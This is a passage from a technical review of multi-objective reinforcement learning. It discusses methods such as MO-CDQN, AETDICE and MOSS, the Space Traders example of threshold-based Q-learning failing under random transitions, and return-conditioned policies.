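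The evidence for MO-CDQN therefore comes from its experiments. Chouaki and colleagues tested it on six standard problems and gave EUPG and MOCAC twice as many training steps. In Fishwood, the agent gathers fish and wood, and needs two pieces of wood for every fish. Chance largely decides what the agent has collected, so this problem is the most useful of the six for judging memory. MO-CDQN found a good policy in under 100,000 steps, while MOCAC took more than 200,000 to do about as well. In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore, and the utility is the product of the two amounts. Only MO-CDQN reached the best policy, even though the other methods trained for 5 million steps. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, MO-CDQN's policy reached the top in fewer than 110 steps, compared with more than 160 for the others.

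In a further experiment, five agents trained at once, each with its own utility. They shared all their experience, so each agent could learn from steps the others chose. The table gives median scores over five runs on two problems. In the fruit-tree problem, the agent walks down a branching tree to a leaf that gives a reward vector. In the four-room problem, it collects three kinds of items.

| Problem and utility | EUPG | MOCAC | MO-CDQN | MO-CDQN with shared experience |
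| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit tree, larger total | 8.06 | 8.05 | 8.55 | 8.52 |
| Fruit tree, smaller total | 3.07 | 2.04 | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Fruit tree, product | 23.98 | 10.64 | 24.78 | 36.04 |
| Four rooms, product | 0.61 | 0.57 | 10.12 | 24.64 |

Sharing beat the earlier methods on nine of the ten utilities tested. Chouaki and colleagues credit wider exploration, but the amount of data may explain as much of the improvement. Each agent that trained alone had 100,000 steps, while each agent in the group learned from all 500,000. The comparison is still fair for a designer who needs all five policies, since the total number of steps is the same. MOCAC beat the older EUPG on five of the ten utilities and did no better overall, but neither had much time to learn in only 100,000 steps.

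The size of the grid limits both MOCAC and MO-CDQN. With 21 values per objective, the network must predict 441 probabilities per action for two objectives, 9,261 for three and about 86 million for six. Chouaki and colleagues used only five values for each of the three objectives in Mountain Car.

### Learning from recorded data

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try an action to see what happens. *AETDICE* presents a method for this setting that covers both ESR and SER. The method applies a function F to each episode's return vector, averages the results, and applies another function G to the average. For ESR, F is the utility and G leaves the average unchanged, while for SER, F leaves the return vector unchanged and G is the utility. A designer can also make both functions non-linear.

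The method has four steps:

1. Add the accumulated reward and the time step to every recorded state, and replace each reward vector with the change it causes in F.
2. Train a network ν that estimates the value of each augmented state. For a recorded step from x to x′ that changes F by c, calculate the advantage e = μ·c + ν(x′) − ν(x), where μ holds one weight for each component of F.
3. Give the step the weight w = max(0, 1 + e/β). The number β sets how strongly the method penalizes departures from the recorded behaviour.
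4. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

The weight w estimates how often the new policy should take a step relative to how often the step appears in the data. If β is 0.1, a step with an advantage of 0.1 gets a weight of 2, one with an advantage of 0 gets a weight of 1, and one with an advantage of −0.1 or less gets a weight of 0. For ESR, the designer fixes μ in advance. If G is non-linear, the program learns μ, and when G rewards balance, it puts more weight on components with low averages.

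In one test problem, a taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The policy trained for ESR consistently served both groups within an episode. The policy trained for SER served only one group per episode and varied which one, which saved travel time and balanced the two groups' averages. In one state at step 25, after three deliveries to the first group, the ESR policy switched to the second group while the SER policy continued with the first. The same algorithm trained both policies, so this comparison is better evidence about the two criteria than the toxic-exposure simulation, where the algorithms differed.

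In a maze with three separate goals, the ESR policy balanced the objectives within each episode but collected an average total of only 86 across them, compared with 214 for the SER policy. On the ESR measure, it scored 6.79 and the SER policy scored −0.19. For ESR alone, AETDICE has no clear advantage over simpler methods. An existing single-objective method for recorded data scored 7.20 in this maze when it was given the augmented state and rewarded with the change in utility.

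AETDICE is more useful when F and G are both non-linear. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for moving in two directions. An exponential F favoured going far in one direction within an episode, and a logarithmic G favoured balance between the two average utilities. Under the learned policy, the robot moved in a single direction in each episode but used both directions across episodes. The policy scored 13.69, and the best alternative scored 13.05. The scores are sums of logarithms, so this difference means that the product of the two average utilities was about 1.9 times as large.

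In another experiment, leaving out an objective made a two-legged robot fall more often. When it maximised only a measure of distance per unit of effort, it walked in a crouch and fell in 21.3% of episodes. With an added utility for staying upright, it fell in 1.7%.

### What to remember, and what the data must cover

An agent can forget the accumulated reward for an objective only if that objective enters its utility as a separate linear term. Suppose the utility is log(1 + R₁) + log(1 + R₂) + R₃, where each R is the total reward for one objective. An extra unit of R₃ always adds 1 to the utility, whatever the totals are, so the agent can forget R₃. An extra unit of R₁ adds about 0.69 when R₁ is 0 but only about 0.10 when R₁ is 9, so the agent has to track R₁, and the same is true of R₂. In a utility such as R₁ × R₃, the value of more R₁ depends on R₃ and vice versa, so the agent has to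 track both.

Each remembered objective adds only one input to the network, but the data have to cover many more combinations of totals. With ten possible totals per objective, two remembered objectives give 100 combinations for each state and time step, and five give 100,000. AETDICE learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't learn much about combinations that are missing from it.

*AETDICE* measures this on a 5 × 5 grid with episodes of five steps. The dataset contained 30 or 100 episodes of random movement. The score is 0 for the random policy and 1 for the best possible policy. The program could relabel the data by copying a recorded step and replacing its total with others that an agent might have had at that point. This is valid because the total doesn't affect how the environment responds. The table gives the results with three remembered objectives.

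| Episodes | Coverage of possible augmented states | Score | Coverage with relabelling | Score with relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 32% | 0.68 | 74% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 61% | 0.81 | 95% | 0.92 |

Adding 97 objectives that entered the utility linearly left coverage at 32% with 30 episodes, with a score of 0.69, which supports the argument that the agent can forget these objectives. Remembering five objectives instead of three did less harm than the number of combinations suggests. Coverage fell from 32% to 24%, but the score rose to 0.83. The scores are not directly comparable because the utility also changed. Episodes also had only five steps, so the totals couldn't get very large.

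Relabelling can't add environment states the dataset never visits. In continuous problems, it may also produce reward totals that no agent could have reached. The main experiments in *AETDICE* did not use relabelling.

On the grid, the learned policy never reached a total absent from the data. But with 30 episodes and no relabelling, it spent 28% of its time in the rarest 5% of recorded augmented states, where it had few examples to learn from. Because the grid was deterministic, the policy could keep to recorded states. In a random environment, an unusual sequence of outcomes could take the agent to a total it had never seen, whatever actions it chose.

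A larger test gave the four-legged robot 100 non-linear objectives. AETDICE scored 3,049, compared with 2,378 for plain imitation of the data. However, all 100 objectives came from the same two rewards, so their totals tended to rise and fall together. Covering 100 unrelated totals would be much harder.

### Making up for earlier unfairness

Memory is especially useful when each objective is the welfare of a different person, because the agent can help whoever has received least so far. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) measures fairness with the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts people's returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so the worst-off person counts most. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, (4,4) scores 4 and (8,0) scores 2.4.

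The paper's method trains one network for many sets of objective weights, so a user can choose the weights after training. A second version adds the accumulated reward to the state, and a third learns policies that randomise. The paper reports fairer results than existing methods in three domains and argues that both memory and randomising can improve fairness.

In the two-step fairness example, a policy that always chooses (4,0) at s₁ has an average return of (6,2), which scores 3.2. A policy that remembers the first reward always finishes with (4,4) and scores 4. But a policy that tosses a coin at s₁ also scores 4, because Siddique and colleagues apply their measure to average returns, as SER does. In discounted problems generally, a randomised policy that uses only the current state can match the average return of any policy with memory. On this measure, memory therefore helps only agents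 that don't randomise. ESR captures the full benefit of memory, which is fairness within each episode.

Siddique and colleagues also show that, for functions of this kind, a fair policy always maximises some weighted sum, but only if the agent may randomise. If it may not, the fairest choice in the mining example is the mixed site, which no weighted sum selects.

### Rewards after training

An agent with a single objective normally needs rewards only while it learns. Once its policy is fixed, it can choose actions from the state alone. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose augmented state includes its accumulated reward still needs to know each new reward after it stops learning, to keep the total up to date.

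An agent that acts on its accumulated reward must keep receiving rewards after training. This is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the program that calculated rewards during training can keep running. It is harder for robots such as those Vamplew and Foale cite, which learn to fold clothes, open doors or handle fluids. These robots perceive their surroundings through cameras, but their training rewards also depend on equipment such as thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers. A robot with one objective needs this equipment only during training, but a robot that acts on its accumulated reward needs it wherever it works, which may cost too much. If a reward sensor fails, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even though its own cameras still work.

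Training in a simulator creates the same difficulty. A simulator can calculate rewards from internal variables, such as the exact force on an object, that a real robot may be unable to measure. In other fields, such as molecular design, obtaining a single reward can require a long simulation or a laboratory experiment.

Some rewards don't depend on a sensor. Nobody can directly measure a quay wall's probability of collapse, so van Remmerden and colleagues' agent has to get it from a model, which the city can keep using after training.

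For other tasks, Vamplew and Foale similarly suggest training a model to predict the reward vector from the state, the action and the next state. This should be easier than building the reward models used to train chatbots, which are learned from people's preferences, because the designer has true rewards during training to use as examples.

The model can be exact if the state shows what happened, as when a taxi's passenger gets out at the right address. Otherwise small errors add up. A model that underestimates the reward by 0.05 at every step will underestimate the total by 5 after 100 steps.

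### When the best policy changes

An agent also can't use a reward model to detect luck that isn't recorded in the state. Vamplew and Foale show this by adding a safe route, which always gives a total of (3,3), to the two-step fairness example. The agent can take this route or the original one through s₁, which is now the risky option. The utility is still the smaller total, and the criterion is ESR.

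| Route | Accumulated reward the agent sees at s₁ | Possible totals | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky, with true rewards | (4,0) or (0,4) | (4,4) | 4 |
| Risky, with predicted rewards | (2,2) | (4,4), (8,0) or (0,8) | 2 |
| Safe | none needed | (3,3) | 3 |

An agent that observes its true rewards should take the risky route and correct the imbalance at s₁. But the model predicts the average of the two possible rewards, (2,2), whichever one the agent received. An agent that learned with true rewards has never seen a total of (2,2) at s₁. Any choice it makes there is wrong half the time, so its average utility is 2. An agent that can't observe its rewards should take the safe route from the start.

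Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that if true rewards won't be available later, the designer should train the agent on the reward model's predictions from the beginning. In their example, the risky route then appears to give (2,2) followed by (4,0) or (0,4), for an apparent total of (6,2) or (2,6). Either total has a utility of 2, so the agent correctly learns to take the safe route.

However, the apparent utility of 2 matches the true average only by coincidence. If the risky route were instead the coin toss between (8,0) and (0,8), the model would predict (4,4), and an agent trained on predicted rewards would prefer that route to the safe (3,3).

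A safer approach is to use predicted rewards only for the agent's memory. During training, the agent would receive the predicted total, as it will after training, but the program would still calculate each episode's utility from the true rewards. The agent would then learn that the original risky route is worth 2 and the altered one is worth 0, and it would choose the safe route in both cases. Vamplew and Foale point towards such methods when they compare the problem to training with "privileged information", meaning facts that a program can use during training but the agent won't have afterwards.

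For SER, the paper notes that an earlier proposal computes the running total from average rewards instead of actual ones. This requires the agent to learn a reward model during training, and it can keep using that model afterwards.

A return-conditioned policy that updates its target, as in Pareto-conditioned networks, should also need rewards, because it has to subtract each one from the desired return. Suppose the agent takes the original risky route with a target of (4,4). If it receives (4,0) and observes this, its new target is (0,4), and one of the actions at s₁ gives exactly that. If it subtracts the predicted reward instead, its new target is (2,2), which neither action gives. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the designer can avoid the problem by recording the chosen plan's rewards during training and subtracting them at the same steps later.

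## Space Traders: a problem that remembering rewards does not solve

An agent that remembers all its rewards can still learn a Pareto-dominated policy. This can happen when the criterion is SER, the utility of the average return vector, and chance affects which states the agent reaches. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) demonstrate this in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* with a two-step problem called Space Traders. They introduced the problem in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (2020).

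### The delivery problem

A trader starts on planet A, takes a shipment to planet B and returns to A with the payment. Each leg has three possible routes. The Direct route is fairly quick, but pirates may attack. The Indirect route avoids the pirates but takes longer. Teleport takes no time but fails most often. If either leg fails, the episode ends.

The first number in each reward vector is 1 when the trader gets home with the payment and 0 at every other step, so its average over many episodes is the probability of success. The second number is minus the time taken. There is no discounting.

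| Planet | Route | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Indirect | 100% | (0,−12) | none | (0,−12) |
| A | Direct | 90% | (0,−6) | (0,−1) | (0,−5.5) |
| A | Teleport | 85% | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| B | Indirect | 100% | (1,−10) | none | (1,−10) |
| B | Direct | 90% | (1,−8) | (0,−7) | (0.9,−7.9) |
| B | Teleport | 85% | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0.85,0) |

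The trader wants to spend as little time as possible on average while completing at least 88% of deliveries. SER suits this aim because the 88% is a success rate over many episodes. A single delivery either succeeds or fails, so an agent that had to meet the threshold in every episode could never risk failure and would have to use the Indirect route both ways.

Three routes at each of two planets give nine deterministic policies. A policy's average return is the average reward of the first leg plus the chance of reaching B times the average reward of the second leg. For Direct-Indirect (Direct on the way out, Indirect on the way back), this is (0,−5.5) + 0.9 × (1,−10) = (0.9,−14.5).

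| Policy | Average return | At least 88% success? | Dominated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect-Indirect | (1,−22) | yes | none |
| Indirect-Direct | (0.9,−19.9) | yes | Direct-Indirect |
| Indirect-Teleport | (0.85,−12) | no | Teleport-Indirect |
| Direct-Indirect | (0.9,−14.5) | yes | none |
| Direct-Direct | (0.81,−12.61) | no | Teleport-Indirect |
| Direct-Teleport | (0.765,−5.5) | no | none |
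| Teleport-Indirect | (0.85,−8.5) | no | none |
| Teleport-Direct | (0.765,−6.715) | no | Direct-Teleport |
| Teleport-Teleport | (0.7225,0) | no | none |

Direct-Indirect is the fastest of the three policies that meet the threshold. It completes as many deliveries as Indirect-Direct but takes 5.4 fewer units of time, mainly because the Direct route saves much more time on the way out than on the way back.

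### Choosing with a threshold

The agent in these experiments ranks its options by thresholded lexicographic ordering. For two objectives, with a threshold T on the first, the rule compares two estimated totals U and U′ as follows:

1. It prefers the option with the larger value of min(U₁, T).
2. If these are equal, it prefers the option with the larger U₂.
3. If these are equal too, it prefers the option with the larger U₁.

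Because of the minimum in the first step, an option gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. With T = 0.88, Indirect-Indirect and Direct-Indirect both score 0.88 on success, so the rule ranks them by time. Teleport-Indirect scores 0.85 and ranks below both, however fast it is. If the agent applied the rule to all nine average returns at once, it would pick Direct-Indirect.

But the agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience a Q-value for each action in each state. It therefore compares only the three routes from its current planet. Its decisions are easiest to follow backwards, starting at B, where the Q-values are the average rewards in the first table. Teleport's Q-value of 0.85 is below the threshold. Direct and Indirect both meet it, and Direct is faster, so the agent takes Direct from B.

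At A, the Q-values then have to assume a Direct return trip:

- Indirect is worth (0.9,−19.9).
- Direct is worth (0.81,−12.61).
- Teleport is worth (0.765,−6.715).

Only Indirect meets the threshold, so the agent settles on Indirect-Direct, which Direct-Indirect dominates.

The threshold lets the trader fail in up to 12% of episodes. The Direct-Indirect policy uses 10 percentage points of this allowance on the way out and takes no risk on the way back. Once the trader has reached B, however, the agent stops counting the risk of the first leg, so it accepts a return trip with a 90% chance of success as if the whole allowance were still available. The Q-values at A correctly predict this choice, so the agent avoids risk on the way out, where taking it would have saved the most time.

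### What the accumulated reward leaves out

An agent that reaches B has an accumulated reward of (0,−12), (0,−6) or (0,0), depending on the route. The first number is always 0 because the agent earns nothing for success until it gets home. Adding the accumulated reward to the Q-values therefore changes the times but not the success rates. The table shows what happens after a successful Direct trip.

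| Route from B | Accumulated reward plus Q-value | True average over all episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect | (1,−16) | (0.9,−14.5) |
| Direct | (0.9,−13.9) | (0.81,−12.61) |
| Teleport | (0.85,−6) | (0.765,−5.5) |

The agent compares the totals in the middle column and again chooses Direct. These totals are correct averages for episodes that reach B, but the threshold applies to all episodes. Only the last column includes the 10% of episodes in which pirates stop the trader on the way out.

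The augmented state can represent the better policy. Even the plain state can, since Direct-Indirect assigns one route to each planet. The agent misses this policy because the selection rule never picks it.

If chance affects only the rewards, it does work for the agent to add up the average reward of each action it has taken, instead of the rewards it actually received. In another example from Vamplew and colleagues, the first step gives (1,0) or (3,0) with equal probability and always leads to the same state, where the agent chooses among five actions. The first objective has a threshold of 4.4. An agent that remembers its actual reward picks one action after (1,0) and another after (3,0), so that every episode meets the threshold, and its average return is (4.6,5). An agent that adds up average rewards always arrives with a total of (2,0) and chooses an action that gives (2.5,6), for an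 average return of (4.5,6), which is better under SER. The agent learned this policy in 19 of 20 runs.

That method works because every episode passes through the same two states, but in Space Traders some episodes never reach B. After taking Direct from A, an agent that adds up average rewards has a total of (0,−5.5) at B, and Direct still looks like the best way home.

Vamplew and colleagues credit the underlying explanation to a 2007 technical report by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, who studied planning with known probabilities. Its main example also appears in *Model-Lite Planning*, a workshop paper by the same three researchers. An action with a cost of 1 leads to one of two branches:

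- In the first branch, which occurs 20% of the time, the agent can succeed for certain at a cost of 50 or with 50% probability at a cost of 10.
- In the second branch, which occurs 80% of the time, it can succeed with 75% probability at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost.

Suppose the agent wants the lowest average cost with at least a 60% chance of success. If it applies this threshold within each branch, it rejects the low-cost plan in the first branch because that plan succeeds only 50% of the time. It then has an 80% chance of success overall, at an average cost of 35. But the first branch occurs only 20% of the time, so the agent could use the low-cost plan there and still meet the threshold overall. Its chance of success would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%, at an average cost of 27.

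A small change to the example shows why no record of the agent's past can determine the right choice. If the costly plan in the second branch succeeds only 60% of the time, choosing the cheap plan in the first branch lowers the overall chance of success to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58%. The agent now needs the certain plan in the first branch, although its state, options and accumulated reward there are the same as before. The right choice depends on what the agent would do in the branch it did not enter, and on how often it enters each branch.

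### Testing possible repairs

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary Q-learning with three possible fixes. They gave each method 20 runs of 20,000 episodes and counted how many runs ended with the best deterministic policy. They then repeated the tests with a learning rate that decayed to zero. The learning rate sets how far each new result moves an estimate, so the estimates can settle as it falls.

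| Method | Version of the problem | Correct runs, constant rate | Correct runs, decaying rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Q-learning | original | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards | original | 10 | 20 |
| Redesigned rewards | extra state | 0 | 0 |
| Global statistics (MOSS) | original | 15 | 20 |
| Global statistics (MOSS) | changed travel times | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-policy choice | original | 14 | 20 |
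| Whole-policy choice | changed travel times | 13 | 19 |
| Whole-policy choice | extra state | 10 | 20 |

The ordinary method adds up average rewards, as in the example with five actions. With a constant learning rate, 13 runs ended with Indirect-Direct, four with Indirect-Indirect, two with Indirect-Teleport and one with Direct-Indirect, the correct policy. With a decaying rate, all 20 runs ended with Indirect-Direct. Better estimates made the agent more consistent, but it no longer found the correct policy, so the one correct run was luck.

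The variety under a constant rate comes from noisy estimates. With a rate of 0.01, each new result moves an estimate 1% of the way towards that result. The estimated success rate of a route that succeeds 90% of the time therefore never settles, and its standard deviation is about 0.02. The threshold is also 0.02 below the true value, so the estimate falls below it roughly one-sixth of the time. Vamplew and colleagues found that an agent can get stuck if its estimate for a good route drops below the threshold late in training, when the agent rarely experiments and may not try the route often enough to correct the error.

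Noise in the agent's estimates does less damage when the utility is a weighted sum, because an option that wrongly looks best must be nearly as good as the true best. This is not guaranteed when the utility has a threshold. If the agent overestimates Teleport's success rate at B by just 0.03, a route that actually falls below the threshold looks best.

**Redesigned rewards.** The simplest fix is to give a reward of −1 on the first objective whenever a trip fails. The total for that objective then ranges from −1 to 1, so the equivalent threshold is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Taking Direct from A has an average reward of −0.1 on this objective, which the agent includes in its total at B. Taking Direct back from B averages 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. Taking Indirect instead gives a total of 0.9, which is above it. With a decaying learning rate, the agent found Direct-Indirect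 in every run.

The repair works only if the penalty arrives in the same step as the risky choice. Ding and colleagues added a state that delays the penalty for a failed Direct trip from A. The average reward for choosing Direct is then 0 again, and a trader who reaches B has no record of the risk. With a decaying learning rate, all 20 runs ended with the Indirect-Direct policy.

**Global statistics.** Multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning, or MOSS, tries to estimate the average over all episodes, including those that miss the current state. For each action a, it calculates

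U(a) = p × (P + Q(a)) + (1 − p) × E₀,

where p is the share of episodes that reach the state, P is the average reward accumulated by then, and E₀ is the average return of episodes that never reach it. If the trader always takes Direct from A, then at B these are p = 0.9, P = (0,−6) and E₀ = (0,−1). The formula gives exactly the true averages in the earlier table, so the agent correctly chooses Indirect.

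Ding and colleagues also tested MOSS with the travel times of the two legs swapped. Indirect-Direct is then worth (0.9,−15.5) and Direct-Indirect (0.9,−18.7), so Indirect-Direct becomes the best policy. MOSS still learned Direct-Indirect in 15 runs with a constant rate and in all 20 with a decaying one. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the agent's exploration during training. A trader who always took Indirect from A would always reach B, but MOSS also counts the episodes in which the agent tried riskier routes. Since episodes that miss B never succeed, the estimated success rate of a Direct return trip is 0.9 × p, where p is the share of all episodes that reach B. This meets the threshold only if p is at least 97.8%.

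Ding and colleagues report that gathering the statistics only from the agent's current best policy also failed, and refer to Ding's 2022 thesis on the same problem for details. One likely reason is that the agent revises one choice at a time. Suppose it currently follows Direct-Indirect in the changed problem. Switching only the first leg gives Indirect-Indirect, which is slower, and switching only the second gives Direct-Direct, which succeeds just 81% of the time. The agent has to change both legs together to reach the better policy, so it can keep the worse policy even when its averages are exact.

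**Whole-policy choice.** The last method learns the average return of each of the nine complete policies. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a policy by applying the threshold rule to these averages, then follows it to the end. Ding and colleagues call the nine choices policy-options, after "options", a standard term for a sequence of actions that an agent commits to in advance. With a decaying learning rate, this method found the best policy in 59 of 60 runs across the three versions of the problem.

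This agent makes no choices along the way, so its remaining errors come from noise alone. With a constant rate, it was right in 14 of 20 runs on the original problem. By a rough calculation, if the nine estimates fluctuate independently, Direct-Indirect should look best about 64% of the time, or in about 13 of 20 runs. Stepwise choice and noise are therefore separate faults. Ordinary Q-learning still has no correct runs when only the noise is removed, and about a third of runs are still wrong when only stepwise choice is removed.

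### The cost of choosing a whole policy

Committing to a whole policy is practical only in very small problems. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state independently, so the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions, two states give 3² = 9 policies, ten states give 59,049, and 20 states give about 3.5 billion. If each policy needed as many trials as in Ding and colleagues' experiments, ten states would require about 130 million episodes.

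Adding accumulated reward to the state makes this worse, because the exponent becomes the number of augmented states. With ten states and 20 possible totals for each, there are 3²⁰⁰ policies, a 96-digit number.

Ding and colleagues suggest that an agent could commit to shorter plans and switch between them only in states where the next transition is certain. This would reduce the number of choices in problems with little randomness, but it would not help in Space Traders, where both planets have routes that can fail. They also mention Vincent's K-learning (2024), which finds the right policy in most runs by basing its estimates on the agent's entire path, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

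An agent that knows the probabilities can avoid listing every policy. MOLAO*, a search method by Bryce and colleagues, keeps a set of non-dominated plans for each state instead of a single best action. In Space Traders, the set for B would contain all three routes home. Combining them with the three routes from A gives nine plans, and the search discards the four dominated ones. The agent can then choose Direct-Indirect from the remaining five before it sets out.

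These sets can also grow quickly. If an action can lead to four states with ten plans each, there are 10⁴ combinations. Bryce and colleagues reduce this number by discarding plans that are only slightly better than another plan. Aspiration-based planning also uses a known model, splitting an average target among the possible branches.

Bryce and colleagues value these sets partly because users can wait to see how events turn out before choosing between objectives. With a threshold on the overall average, waiting to choose can bring back the original mistake. A trader who reaches B and chooses afresh among the three routes home will again be tempted by Direct. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, the agent also needs to know which action in each later state belongs to the plan it chose at the start, and existing algorithms don't always provide this information when transitions are random.

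### Mixing policies

A trader who may randomise can do better than any of the nine policies. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mixture that follows Teleport-Indirect in 65% of episodes and Indirect-Indirect in the other 35%. Its average return is

0.65 × (0.85,−8.5) + 0.35 × (1,−22) = (0.9025,−13.225),

which dominates Direct-Indirect at (0.9,−14.5). If the only aim is to meet the 88% threshold as quickly as possible, the shares can shift to 80% and 20%, which gives (0.88,−11.2).

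The agent can find both policies in the mixture by maximising a weighted sum, which it can safely do one step at a time. If each successful delivery is worth 90 units of time, Teleport-Indirect scores 0.85 × 90 − 8.5 = 68, and Indirect-Indirect scores 90 − 22 = 68. Direct-Indirect scores only 66.5, and no other weighting makes it the best. Both policies in the mixture take Indirect home, so the agent can carry out the mixture without remembering a plan, by tossing a weighted coin at A and always choosing Indirect at B.

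An agent can also mix policies without randomising. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that switch between simple policies from one episode to the next. In Space Traders, such an agent could keep a running average of its success rate, take Indirect from A whenever the average is below 88%, and use Teleport otherwise. This agent does need memory, but it uses it to track the results of past episodes.

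The objection to mixtures is that their results vary widely between episodes. Vamplew and colleagues compare the problem to a fishing company that cares about its average catch, but may not have room to store very large catches and will disappoint its customers with very small ones. Under Direct-Indirect, every successful delivery takes 16 units of time. Under the 65–35 mixture, a successful delivery takes either 10 or 22 units, and the standard deviation of the time spent per episode rises from 4.5 to about 7.1. The overall failure rate hardly changes, but all the losses are now among shipments that go by Teleport, which have a 15% chance of being lost.

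If the user cares only about average returns, as SER assumes, the mixture is better and the objection does not apply. A user who also dislikes variation between episodes has a preference that no function of the average return can express. Vamplew and colleagues suggest maximising SER subject to a limit on how much episodes may vary, and requiring a deterministic policy is one simple form of such a limit.

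### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods such as EUPG can improve a whole policy without listing all the alternatives, because they gradually adjust the probability of each action. For SER, the program can measure the result over all episodes, so it avoids the mistake of judging B in isolation.

An agent can also leave Indirect-Direct by making small changes to its action probabilities in several states at once. Suppose it moves 1 percentage point of probability from Indirect to Teleport at A, and 1.35 points from Direct to Indirect at B. The overall success rate stays at 90%, and the average time falls from 19.9 to about 19.8. An agent that can only replace one route with another, one planet at a time, cannot improve its policy this way.

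The threshold itself causes difficulty, because a small change to a policy usually doesn't affect whether it passes. A designer would normally replace the threshold with a penalty that grows as the success rate falls further below 88%, or with an adjustable penalty for failure.

Policy-gradient methods also tend to produce randomised policies, so the objection about variation applies to them too. Ding and colleagues cite Röpke and colleagues (2024), who found that with non-linear utilities such methods usually moved towards deterministic policies during training, and that a designer could make the final policy fully deterministic. In Space Traders, this last step could be harmful. The fastest randomised policy that meets the threshold uses Teleport from A 80% of the time. If the designer keeps only the most likely action in each state, the policy becomes Teleport-Indirect, which succeeds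 in only 85% of episodes.

Ding and colleagues recommend policy-gradient methods as the first direction for future research but did not test them on Space Traders. The more recent method in *AETDICE* also avoids evaluating each state in isolation, because the weights it learns for the objectives depend on averages over all episodes. However, its experiment used a logarithm of the averages, which changes smoothly, so the result doesn't show how well the method would handle a sharp threshold.

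## Pareto-conditioned networks: asking one network for a chosen return

Choosing a whole policy at the start of an episode worked in Space Traders but is impractical when there are too many policies to list. A return-conditioned policy doesn't need a list, because a single neural network stores many plans and the user picks one by its return vector. Pareto-conditioned networks do this for several objectives, extending an idea published in 2019 for agents with one reward.

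### Predicting the action from the return

Most reinforcement learning methods predict the reward each action will bring and pick the action with the highest prediction. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed swapping the roles of reward and action. The agent receives a command, such as to get a certain reward within a certain time, and a network predicts which action will carry it out.

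The training examples come from the agent's own past, including its failures. If an agent wanders around a maze and collects 3 points in ten steps, the episode shows how to collect 3 points in ten steps, even though it doesn't show how to collect 10. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) make the same argument in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*: the actions in a mediocre episode are the right ones for a policy that aims for that mediocre return. Every episode therefore gives correct examples, unless luck played a part in the result, whereas ordinary imitation learning needs an expert to copy. Training also tends to be more stable than in Q-learning, because the recorded action for a given state and return stays the same, while Q-learning trains its estimates to match other estimates that keep changing.

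Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Their network estimates

P(first action = a | state = s, reward over the next h steps = R).

In a very small problem, a program can find this by counting. It takes all recorded stretches of h steps that start in s and earn R, and computes the fraction that began with a. In their example, the agent starts in s₀. Action a₁ earns 2 and leads to s₁, while action a₂ earns 1 and ends the episode. From s₁, the only action earns −1 and ends the episode. An agent in s₀ has to take a₂ to earn 1 in one step, but a₁ to earn 1 in two steps, because 2 − 1 = 1. The state and the desired return are the same in both cases, so the agent also needs to know the number of steps.

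Counting fails when the data contain no exact match for a command, so the method uses a network that can generalise from similar cases. One episode can supply many examples, because any stretch of it shows how to earn some reward in some number of steps. Schmidhuber estimates that 1,000 steps yield about half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues used only the stretches that run to the end of an episode, because they cared about the total reward for the whole episode.

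To improve, the agent has to aim for more than it has achieved so far. Srivastava and colleagues sampled a target return between the average of the best recorded episodes and one standard deviation above it. The agent then tried to reach the target, and they added the new episode to the data. Kumar and colleagues expected exploration to be a major difficulty for such methods, because finding better episodes depends on chance and on how well the network generalises to returns it has never seen.

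The early results were mixed. Srivastava and colleagues compared their algorithm with established ones on four control tasks, with 20 runs each. It clearly beat the others on a video game, matched or beat them at making a simulated swimmer move, came second or third of three at landing a spacecraft, and learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly. It did better than the others when all rewards came at the end of the episode, probably because its training examples already use the total reward for the rest of the episode. Kumar and colleagues found that conditioning on the return worked less well than conditioning on the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average from the same state. Even the advantage version did worse than the best algorithms of the time.

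For an agent with several objectives, reaching the requested return matters more than getting the highest one. Srivastava and colleagues tested how well a trained spacecraft agent did this by giving it a range of targets and averaging 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98. Some other agents did not respond to very low targets. The program kept only the best episodes for training, so the agents trained on few low-return episodes after the early stages.

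If the target is simply listed next to the state in the input, the network can learn to ignore it. Both teams got better results from designs that multiply signals from the target with signals from the state, so that the target affects how the network processes the state.

Schmidhuber's commands could already contain a vector of rewards and costs, such as time, energy and pain, but the 2019 experiments used a single reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls conditioning on a target reward a widely used strategy. Later versions for several objectives use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

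### The algorithm

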